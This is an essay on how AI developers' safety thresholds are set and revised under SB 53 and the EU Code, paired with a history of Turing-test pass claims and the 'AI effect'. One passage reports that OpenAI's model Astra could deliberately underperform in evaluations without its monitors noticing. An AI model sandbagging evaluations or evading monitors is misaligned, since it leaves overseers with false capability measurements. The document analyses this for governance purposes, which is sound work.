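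Neither company has a threshold for passing as human, and OpenAI did not have one even when it tracked persuasion. When it released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, it rated the model medium for persuasion, a level at which its rules allowed release. In Turing tests that paired GPT-4.5 with real people, judges picked the model as the human 73% of the time. A judge who mistakes a program for a student may be no easier to persuade of anything else.

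Passing as human could still contribute to a danger that the frameworks cover. Long-range autonomy, one of OpenAI's research categories, includes "successful social engineering attacks", in which an attacker tricks someone into giving up a password or access. An AI that could pose as a colleague would be better at this. But OpenAI's research categories have no thresholds, so the ability to pass as human would trigger nothing there by itself. At Google it would matter only as part of a larger ability to change what people believe and do.

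There is a reasonable case for leaving out a threshold for passing as human. Several models could already do this in short conversations by 2025, so the threshold would no longer distinguish the next dangerous model from those already in use. But without it, neither framework requires anyone to act, however cheap and common AI makes ordinary impersonation fraud.

### What the law requires when a threshold changes

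Until 2026 a developer could change its framework without explaining why. Two sets of rules now limit this. One, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework that includes how they define and assess their thresholds. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

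OpenAI and Google have both signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. They must log how and why they changed their frameworks, with dates and version numbers, and give each update to the EU's AI Office. For the public, the Code requires only a summary, and only where publishing one helps to reduce risk.

These rules do more to make developers disclose changes than to limit what they can change. A developer can raise a threshold the week before its model would cross it, as long as it publishes a reason. SB 53 also prohibits materially false statements about whether a developer is following its framework, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A vague threshold will make it harder to show that a statement about it was false.

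In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards required by OpenAI's own framework. A table in the framework requires these safeguards before large-scale internal use of a model with High cyber capabilities, but the next column describes the danger as arising "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require the safeguards only for models with both abilities. Each reading has some support in the text. Before 2026, when SB 53 did not yet apply, the dispute would have been only about whether OpenAI had kept its promises.

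OpenAI (2026) announced a Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May to explain how its practices fit the new rules in California's law and the EU Code. The Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of OpenAI's own approach. According to the *Frontier Governance Framework*, the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently and includes practices that go beyond what the law requires.

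SB 53 counts an incident as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. An attack that killed 500 people would meet that definition but not OpenAI's definition of "severe harm". It is also unclear which of OpenAI's two documents the duty to justify changes covers. If it covers only the governance framework, OpenAI could revise a threshold in the Preparedness Framework and argue that the law did not require it to give a reason.

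The EU Code requires every signatory to assess four risks: harmful manipulation, weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. OpenAI therefore has to consider manipulation for the EU, although it no longer tracks persuasion in its own framework. The Code also asks for at least one risk tier that the model has not reached, unless the developer uses another suitable criterion. Astra has already reached the highest cyber level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, so the framework has no unreached cyber tier for that model.

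Google DeepMind's April 2026 revision was its first under SB 53 and, according to the outside review, the only one it published without a press release. The company explained the new tracked levels in a note added to its September 2025 announcement, where few people had a reason to look.

### Thresholds for ability and thresholds for risk

Publishing a threshold change helps outsiders only if they can tell whether the new threshold is better than the old one. METR compared the safety policies of twelve companies and found that all twelve described how they would be updated. Eight set out conditions for halting development. Only seven committed to capability elicitation, or trying hard to get a model's best performance during tests. Without it, a finding that a model is below a threshold may show only that the testers did not try hard enough. METR counted which elements each policy contained,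 so a weak halting clause counts as much as a strong one.

Even a careful test may measure the wrong thing. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. They found recurring problems in how researchers defined the abilities they were testing, chose tasks and scored answers. These problems weakened the researchers' conclusions. OpenAI faced a version of this problem when Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench.

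Models may also learn to do badly on purpose. OpenAI reported that Astra, when told to underperform in an evaluation, could do so without its monitors noticing. OpenAI had not seen Astra try this unprompted in normal use, but a threshold offers little protection if a model can deliberately score below it. OpenAI's framework suggests assuming the highest score the model might plausibly have achieved. This is sensible, but evaluators will have trouble knowing when to apply the rule if they can't detect the underperformance.

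Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung would start from the amount of risk a company is willing to accept. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), they argue that this gives decisions a principled basis, because people care about harm and a model's abilities are only one of its causes. If the number of attackers doubles or the safeguards improve, the risk changes even though a capability threshold stays the same.

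Suppose a company decides that a model may add at most a one-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe each year. If 100 people a year try to use the model to make a weapon, each attempt may have a chance of success of about one in a million:

1/10,000 ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000

If 1,000 people try, the limit falls to one in ten million. No laboratory trial could measure a probability that small, and the company would have to guess the number of attackers. Koessler and colleagues accept that such estimates are unreliable, so they recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then basing decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. A company that did this would at least have to explain why it set a threshold at one level of ability and not another. Neither OpenAI's nor Google DeepMind's definitions give a numerical explanation.

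The same uncertainty is the best argument for keeping thresholds revisable, so that mistakes can be corrected. OpenAI called its 2023 levels "speculative", and it was right to replace a cyber threshold that required success against all software. The break-in at Hugging Face exposed another gap, since OpenAI had mainly monitored the training runs and internal uses it considered most dangerous, and not every run in which models used tools. OpenAI says it will revise the Preparedness Framework again to cover training and release together.

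But evidence that a threshold is badly set usually appears when a model first comes near it, which is also when the company has the most to gain from moving it.

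## Whether critics changed the standard after each pass

AI developers have revised their safety thresholds as their models came close to them. Defenders of AI have long accused its critics of something similar, called the AI effect, which is replacing a standard with a harder one as soon as a machine meets it. In the history of the Turing test, surprisingly few people held one standard before a result and another afterwards. Critics rejected the announced passes and some proposed different tests, but this shows that they changed their standard only if they had held a different one before the result.

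### The announcements compared

| Program and source of the claim | Pass criterion | Judges and time | Result | Main objection | Proposed next | What depended on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOCTOR (Bobrow's story, undated) | None | One man, unaware of any test; a few lines of typing | He took it for Bobrow | He wasn't judging anything | A more rigorous experiment (Weizenbaum) | Nothing |
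| PARRY, 1972 (Colby and Hilf, who claimed no full pass) | Judges do no better than chance; unclear whether set beforehand | 41 psychiatrists and 67 computer scientists, reading transcripts | 21 and 32 were right | Matching a patient's output explains nothing (Weizenbaum) | Ratings of particular features (Colby) | Support for a theory of paranoia |
| PC Therapist, 1991 (Weintraub) | Match a human's median rank; set six months before | 10 members of the public; about 7 minutes | Below both humans, though 5 judges thought it human | Restricted topics (Shieber) | A prize for discoveries (Shieber) | $1,500 and publicity |
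| Cleverbot, 2011 (Carpenter, with caveats) | A rating above 5 out of 10; unclear whether set beforehand | 1,334 audience votes; 4-minute chats | 59.3%, against 63.3% for humans | Participants may not have known chatbots (Shah) | Nothing specific | Publicity and a record |
| Eugene Goostman, 2014 (University of Reading) | Mistaken for a human over 30% of the time; mark in use since 2008 | 30 judges; 5 minutes for two conversations | 10 didn't identify it, 4 of them "unsure" | The 30% was a forecast (Shanahan) | A comprehension challenge (Marcus) | Publicity |
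| GPT-4.5, 2025 (Jones and Bergen) | Win rate not significantly below 50%; preregistered | 284 students and paid volunteers; 5 minutes | 73% | Short games, untrained judges (Marcus) | Several days of real work (Ng) | Little beyond publication |

Only the Loebner committee and Jones and Bergen clearly put a complete rule in writing beforehand. PC Therapist did not meet the committee's rule, and GPT-4.5 met Jones and Bergen's. The University of Reading had a 30% mark but didn't mention "unsure" verdicts in its announcement. In most of these cases a critic could reject the claim without changing any standard, because nobody had agreed on one with the critics.

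### Where the idea of the AI effect comes from

Pamela McCorduck, who wrote *Machines Who Think*, an early history of AI, noticed that whenever somebody got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, "there was a chorus of critics to say, but that's not thinking". Krašovec (2025) quotes this passage in *The AI effect today* and goes further, arguing that nobody says a task needs no intelligence until a machine can do it.

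The best-known version is a one-line joke by the computer scientist Larry Tesler. Douglas Hofstadter printed it in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) as "Tesler's Theorem", and people usually quote it as "Artificial Intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet". Tesler corrected the wording in his *CV* to "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet", which he said around 1970.

The two versions make different claims. The popular one could simply describe a research field, which spends its time on unsolved problems. Tesler was talking about human pride. He explained that many people define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, so they conclude that whatever a machine or an animal can do must not be intelligence.

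Turing had expected a different cause. In his 1948 report he wrote that two people might disagree about whether the same object was intelligent because one of them had found out the rules of its behaviour. Gonçalves thinks this is one reason Turing wanted average judges, since experts would be tempted to explain the machine away. ELIZA fits this account well, because Weizenbaum published its workings so that people would stop being impressed. Language models fit it badly, because critics still deny that they are intelligent even though nobody can yet write out the rules behind one of their replies as Weizenbaum could for ELIZA.

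Chess is the usual example. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) lists it with arithmetic, memory and theorem proving as abilities that people stopped treating as signs of intelligence when machines became better at them. This seems to fit Tesler's description, although some critics had dismissed chess long before machines played it well. According to Gonçalves, Turing was at first happy to use chess to test machine intelligence. In 1949 the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the philosopher Michael Polanyi insisted on language instead, and Turing's critics dismissed chess because it follows fixed rules. Krašovec's "always" is therefore too strong. The Turing test was itself a harder standard, which Turing accepted from his opponents before any machine had met the easier one.

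Other people stopped treating chess as a test of intelligence because of what they learned from chess programs. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* rejects researchers' earlier argument that a program good enough at chess would produce many insights useful for real-world problems. Hofstadter had predicted in his 1979 book that a program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. After IBM's Deep Blue won a game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1996, Hofstadter told The New York Times that he no longer believed chess required thought. He changed his standard after a machine had met it, but he had a good reason, since Deep Blue could do nothing except play chess, which contradicted his prediction.

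### Protecting what is special about people

Experiments give Tesler's explanation some support. In one described by Stanford Graduate School of Business, Monin and Santoro had about 800 people read an article about either the AI revolution or trees, then rate how essential each of 20 traits is to being human. Those who read about AI gave higher ratings to personality, morality and relationships, which people generally think machines lack.

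*Moving the Goal Posts* reports that after the release of ChatGPT, people in Reddit art forums and critics on Artnet gave more weight to criteria for art that don't apply to AI. Other things may have changed in the art world over the same period, so the researchers also ran a preregistered experiment. Participants who had first judged an AI-made sculpture cared more about such criteria when they then judged a human-made one.

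These studies show that people can shift their criteria in the direction Tesler described, sometimes within minutes, but not that researchers rejected particular Turing test results for this reason. Monin and Santoro asked what makes someone human, not what makes something intelligent. Both experiments also compared groups of people at a single sitting, whereas AI's critics are accused of changing their own standards over decades.

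Stuart Shieber is the best individual to check, because he commented on two announcements more than twenty years apart. In his article on the Loebner Prize, a program passes if a judge cannot tell it from a person in a wide-ranging conversation on any topic. He applied the same standard to Eugene Goostman in 2014. He objected to the Loebner Prize's restricted topics and to the five-minute conversations in the Goostman test, both of which kept judges from ranging widely. GPT-4.5 met his requirement that judges do no better than chance, but anyone applying his standard unchanged could still reject the result because the games lasted only five minutes.

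Most of the other objections are also older than the results people use them against. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* credits the philosopher Keith Gunderson with raising the worry, in 1964, two years before ELIZA, that a superficial program could fool people. It credits Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford (1995) with the point that a test can't easily prove there is no difference between a machine and a person, because a critic can always reply that the experimenters didn't look hard enough. Shieber cites the philosopher James Moor, who argued in 1976 that a pass should count as evidence of intelligence and not as its definition. The demand for hours of questioning, which Marcus made after GPT-4.5's pass, was already in the rules of the Kurzweil–Kapor bet in 2002.

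A standard can be unfair even if it never changes. In The American Scholar's *No Ghost in the Machine*, a self-described critic admits that computers keep performing feats that seem to show thinking while "critics, like me" keep denying it. The essay relies on Ada Lovelace's 1843 remark that a machine can do whatever we know how to order it to perform. The critic has kept the same standard after each new feat, but it seems to be one that no feat could meet.

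### Different people, different standards

A crowd of critics can appear to raise the bar even if none of them changes their mind. Suppose ten critics have fixed standards:

- Two would accept a program that fools 30% of judges for five minutes.
- Three want it to fool at least half.
- Three want hours of questioning by experts.
- Two would accept no conversation as proof of intelligence.

After a result like the one the university announced for Eugene Goostman, eight of the critics object. After GPT-4.5, the critics who asked for a 50% win rate have stopped objecting, and the five who still object all want something harder. A reader who sees only the objections will wrongly think that critics raised their standard from 50%.

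People disagreed about what score counted as a pass. In their 2023 study alone, Jones and Bergen compared GPT-4's score with three pass marks: Turing's 30%, the 50% expected from guessing, and the rate at which judges recognised real people.

There was no agreed definition of intelligence to settle the matter either. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), by the AI researcher François Chollet, says the field still lacked a satisfying one and describes Turing's game as largely an argumentative device, not a literal test. Chollet wrote this four years before GPT-4 came close to 50%, so it can hardly have been an excuse to dismiss language models' passes.

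The sociologist Harry Collins observes that critics of gravitational-wave detection made narrow technical objections to the discoverers' claims, while AI attracts many more kinds of critic. He suggests this may be because anyone who had worked out how humans think might seem to have solved everything that concerns humans (Collins, in *The science of artificial intelligence and its critics*). Collins argues by comparison and doesn't count critics, but his explanation fits the Turing test, where the objectors included philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists, each with a different concern.

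### What a pass can teach

Some people who reject a test after a machine passes it have learned something from the result. Kenneth Colby is the clearest case, because what he learned went against his own interest. When a version of his program PARRY that printed random lines did as well as the real one, he concluded that the test was weak.

It is less clear whether Benjamin Bergen changed his standard. In 2026 he said that seeing machines pass "forces us to rethink what it measures", according to UC San Diego. But he and Jones had done most of that rethinking by 2023, when they concluded that the test could at best offer some support for one kind of humanlike intelligence. They drew this conclusion from a test that no model had clearly passed, in which ELIZA outscored GPT-3.5 and judges explained their decisions mainly by style and by social and emotional traits.

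Gonçalves argues that passing the test has taught two larger lessons. One is that language models improve in characteristic ways once they have enough data and computing power. The other is that a machine can master language from patterns of use, without hand-written rules. Gonçalves doubts that, before machines mastered language, anyone would have said it required no intelligence. This is a fair challenge to anyone who now treats fluent conversation as trivial. But both lessons come from building the models and would be true even if nobody had ever run a Turing test.

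The people who ran the Turing tests changed their positions on the results most clearly. Huma Shah announced a pass in 2014 but by 2016 denied that it was a pass in Turing's sense. In 2023, Jones and Bergen called GPT-4's score of 49.7% ambiguous, partly because real people had scored 66%. In their second experiment, in 2024, GPT-4 scored 54% and real people 67%, and *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* presented this as the "first robust empirical demonstration" of a pass in a two-party test. The second experiment was better controlled and preregistered, so its figures deserve more trust, but that doesn't explain why scoring below real people had become less of an obstacle to claiming a pass. The published version prefaced the claim with "On some interpretations".

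### Who was first

When someone claims the first Turing test pass but leaves out an earlier result, they may have forgotten it or had good reason to think it didn't count. One way to tell is to apply their own rule for what counts as a pass to the earlier programs.

| Claim | What it said about earlier passes | Earlier results under the same rule |
|---|---|---|
| Bobrow's story: "one of the first times" | Left room for others but named none | No rule to apply |
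| Weintraub's advertisement: "first to pass the Turing Test" | Nothing, in the words Shieber quotes | PARRY also fooled half of its ten judges, in 1979 |
| University of Reading, 2014: "for the very first time" | Earlier tests had restricted the conversation | PARRY, arguably |
| Jones and Bergen, 2025: first pass of a "standard three-party" test | The wording leaves room for two-party passes | None in the cases above |

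Weintraub's claim fails by his own standard. The 1991 contest had a similar problem. Shieber, a critic of the contest, reports that it was billed as "the first actual administration of the Turing test", and he reminded readers that PARRY had perhaps been the first program to face a controlled experiment of this kind. Simple forgetfulness can't explain the billing, because Colby had a program in the contest and Weizenbaum, who had mocked the PARRY experiments in print, sat on the committee.

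The University of Reading did better, because Warwick at least gave a reason for setting earlier passes aside. The reason works against PC Therapist but is less convincing against PARRY, which judges in 1979 could interview for up to an hour. The psychiatric interview format narrowed those conversations, but presenting a chatbot as a 13-year-old boy with limited English also narrows a conversation.

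Jones and Bergen made three claims to be first in three years, each with a different qualification. In 2023 they claimed the first 50% success rate "on such a large sample", in 2024 the first robust pass of a two-party test, and in 2025 the first pass of the standard three-party test. All three claims can be true, but problems arose when other people dropped the qualifications. The university did this in its 2026 press release, ignoring the two-party pass the researchers had claimed in 2024.

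Some accounts of Turing tests now omit Eugene Goostman. The 2023 paper's history covers ELIZA, PARRY and the Loebner Prize but not the 2014 event, and a short list of attempts in *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans in displaced and inverted Turing tests* (2024) also leaves it out. The omission is defensible because Goostman did not pass by a 50% standard. But a reader who has only these lists would not learn that a university had announced a pass, or why other researchers rejected it.

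### The same patterns in safety thresholds

Some changes to safety thresholds resemble the AI effect. In these cases the developer effectively says "that's not dangerous", much as the critics McCorduck described said "that's not thinking". In 2023 Anthropic required stricter precautions for a model that could do half of a list of tasks involving self-sufficiency, but a year later it decided that such abilities didn't call for them. In 2026 it dropped the entry-level researcher threshold from its policy, two weeks after admitting that it was struggling to rule out that a model had reached it.

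Differences between people's standards can't explain these changes, because one company wrote both the old rule and the new one. The versions are also dated, so it is far easier for outsiders to show that a safety threshold changed than to show that "the critics" changed their standard.

The incentives are also very different. Weintraub and the University of Reading wanted a pass, and they read doubtful verdicts in the machine's favour. Critics who objected had no power over the result, and the university kept its announcement online. A developer whose model crosses a safety threshold has to pay for safeguards or delay a release, so it has a reason to read doubtful evidence as showing that the model hasn't crossed it, and it can also rewrite the rule. The critics' complaints differ as well. Shieber and Marcus argued that machines had achieved less than people claimed, while critics of the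 safety frameworks usually complain that a company is doing too little about what its models can do.

Developers don't always follow that incentive. Anthropic put stricter protections on Claude Opus 4 while still unsure whether the model needed them. OpenAI declared that GPT-6 Astra had reached its Critical cyber threshold, although the wording left room to argue otherwise. OpenAI had also lowered part of that threshold in 2025.

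A developer that makes a threshold harder to cross or a safeguard easier to meet can say, as Hofstadter could about chess, that experience has shown the old standard to be wrong. Dates help to check this claim, because a lesson that really came from testing a model could not have been available much earlier. Anthropic's doubts about its biology tests are consistent with the claim, since it could hardly have known how little a pass would prove until its models started passing. But in May 2025 it also decided to exclude more insiders from its security standard, on the grounds that attackers were likelier to use a jailbreak. That reason did not depend on anything about Claude Opus 4, so Anthropic could have given it months earlier.
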